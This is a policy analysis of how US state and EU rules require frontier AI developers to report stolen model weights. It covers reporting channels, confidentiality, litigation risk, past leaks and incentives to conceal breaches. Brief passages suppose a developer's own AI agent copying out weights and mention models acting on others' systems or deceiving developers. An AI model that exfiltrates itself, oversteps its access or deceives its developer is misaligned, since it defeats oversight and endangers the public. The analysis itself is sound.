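The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to act legal, this resembles data protection law, where a report does not automatically lead to sanctions, but it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. The assurance gives the developer limited protection, because the AI Office can still investigate the facts in the report, as it did after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion.

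### Where to file

Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can file incident reports, and where large developers submit their summaries of risk from internal use. The Center exists to share information about cyber threats, and state law gives the FBI and the federal Department of Homeland Security seats on it. A report filed there may therefore reach federal investigators sooner than readers would expect of a report to an emergency services office, although the AI law doesn't require Cal OES to pass it on.

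Anyone can use the portal, so Cal OES may hear of an incident from a security researcher before the developer reports it. The agency must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

New York's new office had no name when the law firm Davis Polk described it in *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The office must set up two reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but does not appear to have opened either by December 2026. If neither is open when a developer needs to report, the developer should write to the Department of Financial Services and keep proof of when it did so. A developer that follows an approved federal rule instead must send the office a copy of each federal report when filing it.

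In Illinois, both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General receive the reports. The agency must set up the filing mechanism in consultation with the Attorney General, but it does not seem to have published one yet. The act doesn't say that one submission counts for both offices, so a developer should send the report to each.

The developer reports to the AI Office by filling in a template, which the Commission issued as PDF and Word files, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). Ordinary email would be a poor way to send an account of a security failure, especially if the intruder may still be reading the company's mail, so the developer should agree on an encrypted route with the AI Office before it needs one.

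The AI Act is less clear about when developers should also report to national authorities. Recital 115, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, names them as recipients alongside the Commission, but Article 55 adds "as appropriate" and doesn't define when that is. The most likely case is an injury in a particular country. If a theft has no known victim, a developer has little reason under the AI Act to report it to any of the 27 member states.

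A developer can also warn its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats that include unauthorized access to frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the signatories. The Institute found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. A warning through the Forum does not replace any legal report.

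### Who else in government may read a state report

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records requests | Reports exempt | Reports exempt, including copies sent to other government bodies | Reports exempt |
| Who may receive a copy | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities; the office must consider sending it to the Attorney General | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
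| Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security | Officials must "strongly consider" the risks before sharing | The office "may consider" the risks | Same as California |
| Annual public-safety report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

California officials must consider the risks, but they can still decide that the legislature needs to see a report despite the trade secrets in it. The developer cannot veto that decision, and the act does not require officials to tell the developer about it. New York's rule protects developers even less because considering the risks is optional, and "other governmental entities" could include another state or a foreign regulator.

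In New York, the office that receives reports must consider forwarding them to the Attorney General, who can sue large developers for penalties if they fail to report. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives every report directly.

The public-records exemptions cover reports of critical safety incidents, and a theft of model weights that has injured nobody is almost never one. A developer's voluntary report of such a theft to Cal OES may therefore fall outside the exemption in the AI law. California's public-records law separately exempts critical infrastructure information that companies voluntarily give Cal OES. That exemption might cover the report, but a developer should confirm this with the office before sending anything sensitive.

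The exemptions are also state law, so they do not apply to a copy held by a federal agency. Anyone can request that copy under the federal Freedom of Information Act. The agency could refuse under the exemption for confidential commercial information, which the US Supreme Court read broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

California and Illinois require officials to restrict "reports related to internal use" to staff with a specific need to know. This restriction appears beside the rule on summaries of internal risk, so it probably covers only those summaries. A developer whose own agent copied out the weights could argue that its incident report is also "related to internal use", but a developer that lost its weights to an outside thief could not, although its report may be just as useful to an attacker.

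### How anonymous the annual reports can be

All three states must publish or send lawmakers "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents their officials have reviewed. They must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's first report goes to the Legislature and the Governor.

Removing a developer's name does little to hide its identity when there are few developers. Suppose a state covers eight companies and its annual report counts one incident. An outsider guessing at random would have a one in eight chance of naming the right company. Each of the seven companies that did not report could rule itself out, which would raise its chance to one in seven. If the state covered only two developers, the other one would know for certain. The lists of large developers that New York and Illinois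 will publish make identification easier.

Other public information can make the developer even easier to identify. In the March 2027 example, the listed developer files a Form 8-K about the theft on 11 March. If New York's January 2028 report counts one theft of weights that led to an injury, readers can easily match it to the filing. They would already know about the theft, but the annual report would reveal that the developer had linked it to an injury.

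Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, generally withholds counts from 1 to 10 so that readers cannot identify patients. A state that applied the same rule to frontier AI incidents might never publish a number other than zero. It could combine several years or report only broad categories of incident, but either would make the report less useful to lawmakers deciding whether the rules work.

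### Confidentiality in the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep information they obtain under the Act confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Article 55 applies this duty to reports from providers of systemic-risk models. Officials may request only strictly necessary information and must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures.

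The rule still lets authorities share information with each other and issue warnings, so authorities in several countries may see a report sent only to the AI Office. A national authority investigating a high-risk system built on a general-purpose model can ask the AI Office for information it needs but can't get from the provider. The Commission and member states may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

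A 2001 regulation lets EU citizens and residents request documents that the Commission holds. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A theft report would probably fall under at least one of these exceptions while the incident was unresolved. The case for secrecy is weaker several years later, when the developer has fixed the flaw and retired the model.

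These rules protect a report's contents better than its existence, which a Commission spokesman publicly confirmed in OpenAI's case in September 2026.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits

A court can still order disclosure of a report that is exempt from public-records requests. A person injured with the help of a stolen model could sue the developer for negligence and demand the report in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. California's public-records law does not affect litigants' discovery rights. The New York and Illinois acts don't allow private lawsuits over violations of the acts, but they preserve remedies under other laws, so a negligence claim could still go ahead.

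The victim does not need the government's copy, because the developer has its own. If a party subpoenaed Cal OES instead, the office could claim a state privilege for information that officials received in confidence, and a judge would weigh that claim against the need for the evidence. A judge can also restrict who may read a document in the case, which would keep the report from the public but not from the victim's lawyers.

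The second item on the state list creates the most legal risk. To explain why a theft qualifies, the developer has to write that the breach resulted in an injury, which is close to what a victim has to prove. American courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it, and the state acts do not contain the Commission's assurance about wrongdoing. The developer can reduce the risk by writing that it reasonably believes the copy contributed to the injury and is still investigating. In New York, it also keeps its express right to argue that someone else was responsible.

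CIRCIA gives companies much stronger protection. Courts cannot admit a company's CIRCIA report as evidence or order its disclosure in discovery, and the same applies to documents that the company created solely to prepare it. The underlying logs have no such protection. Legislators could add a similar clause to the AI laws to protect the report without hiding the facts from an injured person.

Sharing an investigation report with regulators can also weaken a company's claim to keep it confidential. After Capital One's 2019 breach, customers sued and asked for a report that the security firm Mandiant had written for the bank's lawyers. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over, reasoning that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. The court also noted that the bank had given the report to four regulators, its accountant and about 50 employees.

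A victim's lawyers will therefore probably ask for the developer's report to the AI Office as well. Article 78 binds the authorities, not the developer, and American courts can order companies to produce documents despite foreign secrecy rules. The root cause analysis in the final EU report would probably interest those lawyers more than the one-page state report.

### The first reports on the 400-gigabyte theft

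The developer has to send its initial report to the AI Office on 8 March 2027. At that point it knows of no injury. The table assumes that the copying began on 26 February, that the weights were on a cloud host's servers, and that the developer has since disabled the stolen account.

| Item | What to state | What to mark as unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Copying from about 26 February to 1 March; confirmed on 3 March | Whether the thief had access earlier |
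| Harm | None known | Whether anyone has used the copy |
| Chain of events | Someone used a stolen employee account to read the weights file and send 400 gigabytes to an outside address | Who did it, how they got the login, and whether they have the complete model |
| Model | Name, version and most dangerous known abilities | Whether the thief also took other versions |
| Evidence | Storage logs and traffic records, with the dates they cover | Anything that happened during gaps in the logs |
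| Response | Disabled the account, replaced keys, preserved logs and told the police | Whether the thief has another way in |
| Recommendations | Warn other customers of the same host; watch for offers to sell the model | Which other customers the thief reached |

The developer should leave out the employee's name, the network addresses of its storage servers and the locations of its remaining copies of the weights. It should describe an unfixed security flaw only in general terms and give the details in the final report, after fixing it. The Code expressly allows redactions only where other EU law requires them, but it also ties the level of detail to the severity of the incident. None of the seven items specifically requires instructions that would let someone repeat the theft.

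The report has to include some information that would be useful to an attacker. The dates and the volume together show that the thief sent out about 12 megabits per second for three days before anyone acted. The AI Office needs both, so the developer should lower the alert threshold on its traffic monitoring before it files the report.

By 10 April the developer also owes reports to New York and Illinois because of the gas injury. The acts ask for "the date" of the incident, but the theft and the injury happened on different days, so it should give both. The short statement could read:

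> Between about 26 February and 1 March 2027, an unknown person copied weights of our model without authorization. On 7 April we matched them to a file from a suspect's computer. We reasonably believe that the copy helped the suspect carry out a gas release that seriously injured one person. We do not know who else has a copy. The theft was not associated with our internal use of the model.

The statement should not describe the mistake that the model corrected for the attacker, because that would help anyone who tried the same thing. The police already have the saved conversations and can share them with specialists who need them. The developer should also leave out the victim's name and medical details.

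The developer should not make reassuring claims it can't support, such as that nobody else has the weights. New York and Illinois prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Officials in different places may compare reports, so the developer should prepare every report from the same dated list of facts and record what it learns after sending each one.

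## Past leaks and intrusions tested against today's definitions

By December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. But smaller models have leaked several times, and intruders and employees have taken other secrets from the leading AI companies. For each event, it is useful to ask whether the rules that will be in force in 2027 would require a report of what actually happened, and whether the answer would change if the model had been a frontier model.

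### Leaks of the weights themselves

**NovelAI, October 2022.** NovelAI is a subscription service that generates stories and pictures, mostly in the style of Japanese animation. Its American developer, Anlatan, announced that on 6 October someone had broken into its account on GitHub, a site where companies store code. Within days the weights of its image generator were circulating as a free download. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder.

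Anlatan told the public about the breach and then pursued websites that spread the files. It complained in a takedown notice to GitHub that it had twice caught the same user distributing "our model and development code". A discussion thread on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, quotes a notice of 12 November 2022 about leaked checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. The thread is weak evidence, since another user in it denies that Anlatan had sent the model's uploader any notice. The known harm is commercial, because anyone could run a paid product for free.

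**LLaMA, March 2023.** Meta announced its language model LLaMA in late February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, CyberScoop reported. On 3 March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Vice called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Futurism's *Loose Lips* inferred that the leaker was probably someone with early access, but Meta has never named the leaker.

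When journalists asked about the leak the following week, Meta did not deny it and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent takedown requests to some sites. In June, two US senators asked the company in a letter how the leak had happened. Hobbyists built many chatbots on the leaked weights, but nobody has traced an injury to them.

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, and people on 4chan noticed that it was unusually good. According to The Decoder, early tests put it level with or ahead of Mixtral, the best model the French developer Mistral had released openly.

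In a post that TechBriefly (2024) dates to 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The copy carried a watermark, and someone had compressed it by rounding the weights. Mensch left a comment on Hugging Face suggesting that the uploader might consider giving Mistral credit, but did not demand that the site remove the files. Nobody has reported any harm.

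A copy of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, appeared online for download on 22 July 2024, one day before Meta released the weights publicly. The source of the early copy is not publicly known.

### Thefts of other secrets

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, citing two unnamed people. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. A caption in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) adds that the breach did not reveal the code behind those systems.

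OpenAI executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, so outsiders learned of the intrusion more than a year after it happened. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that OpenAI said it had found and fixed the underlying problem. The known harm is the loss of the design details.

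The main criminal case against an insider at an AI developer also concerns design information. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* lists their subjects as Google's AI chips, the systems that let chips communicate, and the software that coordinates thousands of them. Nobody has said that the files contained weights. While still employed at Google, Ding founded a company in China that proposed to build similar computing systems.

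According to the indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, so Google's monitoring did not detect the original files leaving. After learning of the Chinese company, Google searched his network history and found the uploads in January 2024, about 20 months after they began. It then told the FBI, and the public learned of the theft from the indictment in March 2024.

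A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of trade-secret theft and economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that a federal judge had thrown out part of the verdict. Judge Vince Chhabria, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, found that the evidence did not show that, at the time of the uploads, Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The seven trade-secret convictions stand. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution.

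In a newer case at OpenAI, staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, according to the Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. Five days later they found a similar device in a bag belonging to an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan. Federal authorities arrested him on 9 October, which suggests that OpenAI contacted them quickly this time. He is charged with illegally intercepting conversations rather than stealing trade secrets, although the suspected motive is similar. The charge carries a maximum of five years in prison, and no court has yet decided whether he is guilty. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a judge has kept him in custody.

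### Access to a restricted model and an accidental release in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable of cyberattacks for general release, and offered it to about 40 organizations. Members of a private group on the chat platform Discord were using it the same day. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had a login. The group guessed where the model was hosted, partly from details leaked from Mercor, a startup that works with AI developers. The group built simple websites with the model and, according to Bloomberg's source, could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

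Accounts differ on what Anthropic conceded. Landymore, in *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI*, writes that the company had found no evidence of unauthorized access to Mythos. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had no sign of access beyond the contractor's environment, and Business Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos breached! Unauthorised access raises security concerns* reports no sign of an effect on Anthropic's own systems. The two narrower accounts are more plausible, because the group gave Bloomberg proof that it was using the model. None of the three describes anyone copying the weights.

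A few days earlier, a faulty release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had exposed about 500,000 lines of the tool's source code in roughly 1,900 files, Fortune (2026) reported on 31 March. The package did not contain model weights. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and told Fortune that the exposure was "not a security breach".

The intrusions at Fireworks AI in the autumn are the closest thing to a confirmed theft of weights in 2026, but the company said only that they affected "incomplete models" belonging to some customers. Nobody has reported that any of these was a frontier model. In the Hugging Face, DseWiki and RubyGems incidents, the models acted on other people's systems, and there are no reports that their weights left OpenAI.

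The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. OpenAI kept one intrusion from the public for more than a year, and Google took 20 months to notice an employee's uploads. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were "at or just below" level 3 of RAND's five security levels, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report, which does not allege any theft. If it is right, neither company has the defenses RAND thinks necessary against a leading foreign intelligence service, which might also be good at hiding a theft.

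### The events as they happened

Three of the four leaked models are far too small for the AI laws. A standard estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the word fragments it trains on. LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (6.5 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations.

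Llama 2, the starting point for Miqu, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which works out to 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Mistral has not published how much more computation it used, but it would have had to add almost eleven times as many operations to reach the EU threshold. NovelAI's generator was an adapted version of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model whose developers reported 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. Even at the chip's top speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second, that comes to 1.7 × 10^23 operations.

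| Leaked model | Estimated training operations | Share of the EU threshold (10^25) | Share of the state threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image generator | At most 1.7 × 10^23, plus Anlatan's own training | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| LLaMA 65B | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| Miqu | 8.4 × 10^23, plus Mistral's retraining | 8.4% | 0.84% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |

Only Llama 3.1 passes either threshold. EU rules would still not have required Meta to report the model's leak, because the company has not signed the Code and the leak caused none of the harms in Article 3(49).

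General reporting rules would have added little in these four cases. Anlatan was probably too small for CIRCIA as proposed and for NIS2, so it would have had to report only if the stolen repositories held customers' personal data. Meta has to disclose material incidents on systems it owns or uses, but the LLaMA copy probably came from a researcher's computer. Investors would also have had little reason to care about the leak, because Meta was already giving the model to researchers for free.

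Model size does not change the outcome for the other five events. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are large enough for the AI laws to cover them, or probably soon will be, but nobody took weights.

### The same events with a frontier model

Suppose each model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and its developer was a large listed company that had signed the Code and sold access to its models in the EU and all three states. Suppose also that CIRCIA's final rule follows the proposal and that NIS2 treats the developer as a cloud provider. The intruder, the method, the known harm and each model's strength relative to those anyone could download at the time stay the same.

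| Event | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | RAISE Act as first signed | EU Code | General rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | No | No | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMA, 2023 | No | No | Probably yes | Unclear | Probably no |
| Miqu, 2024 | No | No | Probably no | Unclear | Probably no |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | No | No | No | Unclear | Probably no |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | No | No | No | Probably no | Probably yes |
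| Ding's files from Google, 2022–23 | No | No | No | Probably no | Probably yes |
| Recorders at OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | No | No | Arguably yes | Probably no | Possibly |
| Claude Code, 2026 | No | No | No | Probably no | Possibly |

The results are the same under **SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act**, which share a definition, and would be the same under the Illinois act. The four leaks of weights are not reportable because nobody is known to have been injured. Nobody obtained weights in the cases of the forum, Ding, the recorders and Claude Code. The Discord group only sent requests to Mythos, which stayed on its server. None of the nine events is reportable under the other clauses, because none involved mass harm, an uncontrolled model that injured someone, or a model that deceived its developer.

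**The RAISE Act as first signed** would have covered the NovelAI and LLaMA leaks if the developer's own tests showed that the model could help someone cause mass casualties. Once anyone can download such a model and remove its refusals, the increase in risk is easy to demonstrate. The Miqu leak would probably not have been covered, since the model was only about as good as those Mistral had already released. The Llama 3.1 leak would not have been covered because it gave people the weights just one day early.

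Mythos is the most interesting result in that column. The original act's list included "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as well as theft of its weights. Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, but hobbyists got in on the first day with a borrowed login and a correct guess, which is evidence that a criminal could have done the same. Anthropic could have replied that this group did nothing dangerous and that it could cancel the login, whereas it could not recall stolen weights. A court would have had to decide whether a harmless break-in can demonstrate a risk of catastrophe.

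**The EU Code** clearly covers the NovelAI breach on the better reading of Measure 9.3(2), because an outsider reached weights in the developer's private storage. Whether it covers the LLaMA, Miqu and Llama 3.1 cases depends on how the definition treats copies that a developer has handed over, or on where the leaked copy came from. The forum, Ding's files and the Claude Code release probably fall outside the definition because none of them contained model weights. The Code does not define "associated assets", which leaves some doubt, particularly about Ding, who took details of Google's model-training software. That phrase would not cover conversations in a meeting room, which are not stored assets.

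The Discord group's use of Mythos probably isn't exfiltration, because its members never reached the stored weights. Landymore notes that the EU had no access to Mythos, so Anthropic could have argued that the model was not yet on the European market.

The general rules fit intrusions into a company's own systems. A developer of NovelAI's size would probably have to report its intrusion to CISA and, under NIS2, to a national authority, and it would have to file a Form 8-K if the theft was material. The OpenAI forum breach and Ding's taking of files would probably be reportable under NIS2, which covers the exfiltration of trade secrets whether or not they include weights. LLaMA and Miqu almost certainly leaked from someone else's computers, so these rules probably don't apply to them, and Llama 3.1 would have been public a day later in any case. The recorders captured speech rather than data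 on a computer system.

CIRCIA might apply to the Mythos case because the group got in through a vendor, but only if this counts as a compromise of the vendor and not just one employee's misuse of a login. The Claude Code release doesn't fit CIRCIA, which concerns acts without lawful authority, because authorized staff released the code by accident. Under NIS2, an incident can be accidental, so a company could have to report that it had exposed trade secrets even if it was right that the event was "not a security breach" in the ordinary sense.

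### Accidental publication

A terabyte of weights would be noticed in a software package like the Claude Code release, but an employee could similarly expose the file by making a storage folder public. The state laws handle this poorly because they cover "unauthorized" access, and a stranger who downloads a file from a public address has not bypassed any safeguard.

In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court concluded that collecting data from public web pages probably isn't access "without authorization" under the federal hacking statute. A developer that published its weights by mistake could cite that decision to argue that the downloads, and any injury that followed, were outside the weights clause. But the state laws have a different purpose. They protect the public from models that developers meant to keep private, so authorization should depend on what the developer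 intended. The employee who exposed the file also lacked authority to publish it.

The RAISE Act as first signed avoided this argument by listing "inadvertent release" separately from theft and unauthorized access. New York dropped those words when it adopted California's definition.

### Licensed recipients who leak

The leaker of Miqu had the file legitimately, and the leaker of LLaMA probably did too. The state laws can still cover such a person, because permission to hold the weights doesn't include permission to publish them, and the people who download the leaked weights have no permission. If either model had been a frontier model and someone had used a leaked copy to injure a person, the weights clause would probably apply.

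The developer would have more trouble with the evidence. After LLaMA leaked, approved copies at many research institutions and unapproved copies elsewhere had identical weights. A file on an attacker's computer could have come from either, and only an unapproved copy clearly involves a breach. Mistral's watermark was a partial solution. A developer that watermarks each customer's copy differently can trace a file to the customer it came from, although a customer who knows about the watermark may try to remove it.

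Under the Code, a developer could argue that a licensed recipient is not an "unauthorised actor" and that the recipient's computer is not the developer's "secure storage". The storage argument is weaker if the developer listed that computer in the registry of locations that the Code asks signatories to keep, because the developer has then treated it as a place where it must protect the weights. Either way, a developer that justified releasing its model by limiting who could hold the weights would probably have to update its Model Report.

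Meta and Mistral learned of their leaks quickly only because the leakers posted the files in public, where thousands of people could examine them. A private sale to a single buyer would probably have gone unnoticed. None of the AI laws requires a recipient to tell the developer about a leak, so the developer has to require this by contract.

### Models meant to be shared

The weights clause largely does not apply to a developer that publishes its weights, because anyone may download them. Suppose two developers have equally capable frontier models, and a poisoner uses each model to injure one person. If the first developer's model leaked from its servers, that developer must report the injury to all three states. If the second developer deliberately published its weights, it does not have to report the same kind of injury. It would have to report only if the harm met the catastrophe clause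 or the model itself caused the injury through a loss of control.

License terms could narrow this gap for some models. The common MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses don't restrict how people use a model, but some others, such as Meta's Llama license, forbid illegal use. If someone removes the refusals from a model with that kind of license to plan an attack, a regulator could call this an "unauthorized modification". That reading is strained, because such licenses generally let users change the weights and restrict only what they do with the result.

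The Llama 3.1 leak shows the opposite problem. If a company like Meta had signed the Code and an outsider had copied the weights from its servers the night before publication, the company would seem to owe the AI Office a report within five days, on the better reading of Measure 9.3(2). By the time the report was due, anyone could have downloaded the weights from the company's website. The AI Office could learn about the company's security from the report, but not about any new danger to the public.

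## Why developers keep breaches quiet and what makes them report

When someone steals model weights, often only the thief and the developer know. Whether a reporting duty works therefore depends on how much the developer expects to lose by reporting the theft, compared with staying silent and being found out.

### The cost of reporting and the cost of silence

Reporting a breach can harm the developer in ways that silence might avoid. Customers who trust the developer with confidential data may leave, and a listed company's share price may fall. Anyone harmed through use of the stolen copy can use the report in court. If the report leaks, other attackers learn which defense failed. The loss from the theft itself doesn't affect the decision, because the developer bears it either way.

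A developer that stays silent saves those costs only if nobody finds out. If someone does, it faces the same publicity plus a fine.

| Regime | Maximum fine for failing to report | Who can be fined | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Large frontier developers | Attorney General |
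| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Large frontier developers | Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Providers of general-purpose models | European Commission |

The New York figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026), which describes the terms the governor agreed with the bill's sponsors. California's maximum was $10 million until the amendments of September 2025 cut it, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

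Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, turned this comparison into a formula. Let R be the cost of reporting, F the fine, and p the chance that someone discovers the breach. Reporting costs R for certain. Silence costs p × (R + F) on average. The two are equal when:

p = R ÷ (R + F)

Staying silent costs a developer less if the chance of discovery is below the break-even probability. Suppose the developer in the March 2027 example has an annual turnover of $20 billion and expects reporting the gas injury to cost it $20 million in lost customers, legal fees and a settlement with the victim. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, the break-even probability is 20 ÷ (20 + 1), or about 95%.

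| Fine the developer expects | Amount | Chance of discovery at which silence stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum | $1 million | 95% |
| First-violation maximums in all three states | $3 million | 87% |
| California's maximum before the 2025 cut | $10 million | 67% |
| A tenth of the EU maximum | $60 million | 25% |
| The EU maximum | $600 million | 3% |

Under the state laws alone, this developer would save money by staying silent unless it was nearly sure of exposure. With the EU fine added, reporting would save money even if the developer expected to pay only a fraction of that fine. A company whose weights were stolen without any known harm could still hope to avoid the EU fine, because the Commission might fail to show that the Act required a report. The three states impose no fine for failing to report such a theft, so the formula gives 100% and the state AI laws provide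 no financial reason to report it.

The result depends heavily on R, the cost of reporting. If a report to a state office stays confidential, it might cost the developer only $1 million. California's fine would then make silence more expensive than reporting, on average, whenever the chance of discovery is above 50%. So the rules that exempt these reports from public-records requests also make developers more willing to file them.

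The formula also assumes that publicity costs the same whether the developer discloses the breach or someone else exposes it. If exposure after a cover-up cost $60 million instead of $20 million, the Californian break-even would fall from 95% to 20 ÷ 61, or 33%. For a large developer, how customers and courts react to concealment probably matters much more than the state fine.

### What studies of hidden breaches found

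*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) covers 276 attacks on 156 US-listed companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before an outsider found it, or at the same time. In 47, the company had known about the attack for at least two days and said nothing before an outsider revealed it. The companies described the other 86 as immaterial.

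In the month after news of an attack, share prices fell relative to the market by an average of 0.72% when the company had disclosed the attack and 3.56% when it had withheld it. If the whole difference were punishment for hiding the attack, exposure would cost about five times as much as disclosure, and companies would lose more on average by staying silent once the chance of discovery passed about 20%, even with no fine. But part of the difference reflects the severity of the withheld attacks, which averaged 4.92 on an index from 0 to 10, compared with 4.32 for the disclosed ones. That gap is only weakly significant, but it fits the researchers' main conclusion that companies tend to disclose mild attacks and withhold serious ones.

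They also estimated how suspicious investors have to be before managers disclose an attack. In their model, investors can't tell whether a silent company is hiding an attack, so they mark its shares down by the chance of a hidden attack times the average hidden loss. Managers disclose any loss smaller than that markdown. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and this cutoff, the cutoff is twice their average of 0.72%, or 1.44%. Dividing that by the average hidden loss of 3.56% suggests that managers disclose once investors see about a 40% chance of an attack. This estimate is uncertain because the 0.72% average loss was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

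All 47 withheld attacks eventually came to light. The sample excludes attacks that companies hid successfully, so it can't be used to estimate what share of breaches stays secret.

Developers whose weights are stolen are probably less likely to be found out than the companies in the study, and so more tempted to keep quiet. About three quarters of the breaches in the study exposed confidential data such as card numbers and passwords. Stolen card numbers lead to fraud, which banks and customers notice. At the American retailer Target, for example, card companies and customers revealed the theft before Target did. Nobody outside the developer has a similar reason to notice that a weights file has been copied.

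Another of the study's results suggests that the leading AI developers are less likely to hide a breach. Companies that withheld news of attacks had fewer stock analysts following them (about 10 on average, against 14) and more reported weaknesses in their financial controls. Journalists, researchers and investors watch OpenAI and Anthropic closely. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold gets much less attention and also faces no state fine.

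Later research suggests that clear rules help. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade their own company's shares before an attack became public if state law plainly required them to report the attack, and more likely to if the reporting threshold left room for judgment. The study measured trading, not reporting, but it raises a concern about the injury condition in the state AI laws, which leaves the developer to judge whether a stolen copy contributed to someone's injury.

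Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that share prices fall briefly when a company's first hack becomes public, while the effects on company policy last up to five years. Executives may therefore overestimate what disclosure costs shareholders, or they may be worried about their own jobs.

Staff also report pressure from above. In a 2025 Bitdefender survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals, 58% said they had been told to keep a breach confidential when they believed it should be reported, up from 42% in 2023. Bitdefender sells security products, and some respondents may have been wrong to think the law required a report, but the numbers are too high to dismiss.

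### Why fines need audits

In Laube and Böhme's model, a fine has no effect, however large, unless someone might discover the breach. In the model, only government audits uncover hidden breaches, and the researchers doubted that governments could run enough of them. If the cost of reporting equals the fine, governments would have to audit half of all companies for the fine to work. Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, so it would have needed more than 40,000 audits per period.

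This objection largely disappears for frontier AI, because auditing every large developer would take perhaps a dozen audits a year. The harder problem is that the model assumes audits detect every breach. An auditor who arrives a year after a theft of weights may find that the storage logs have expired.

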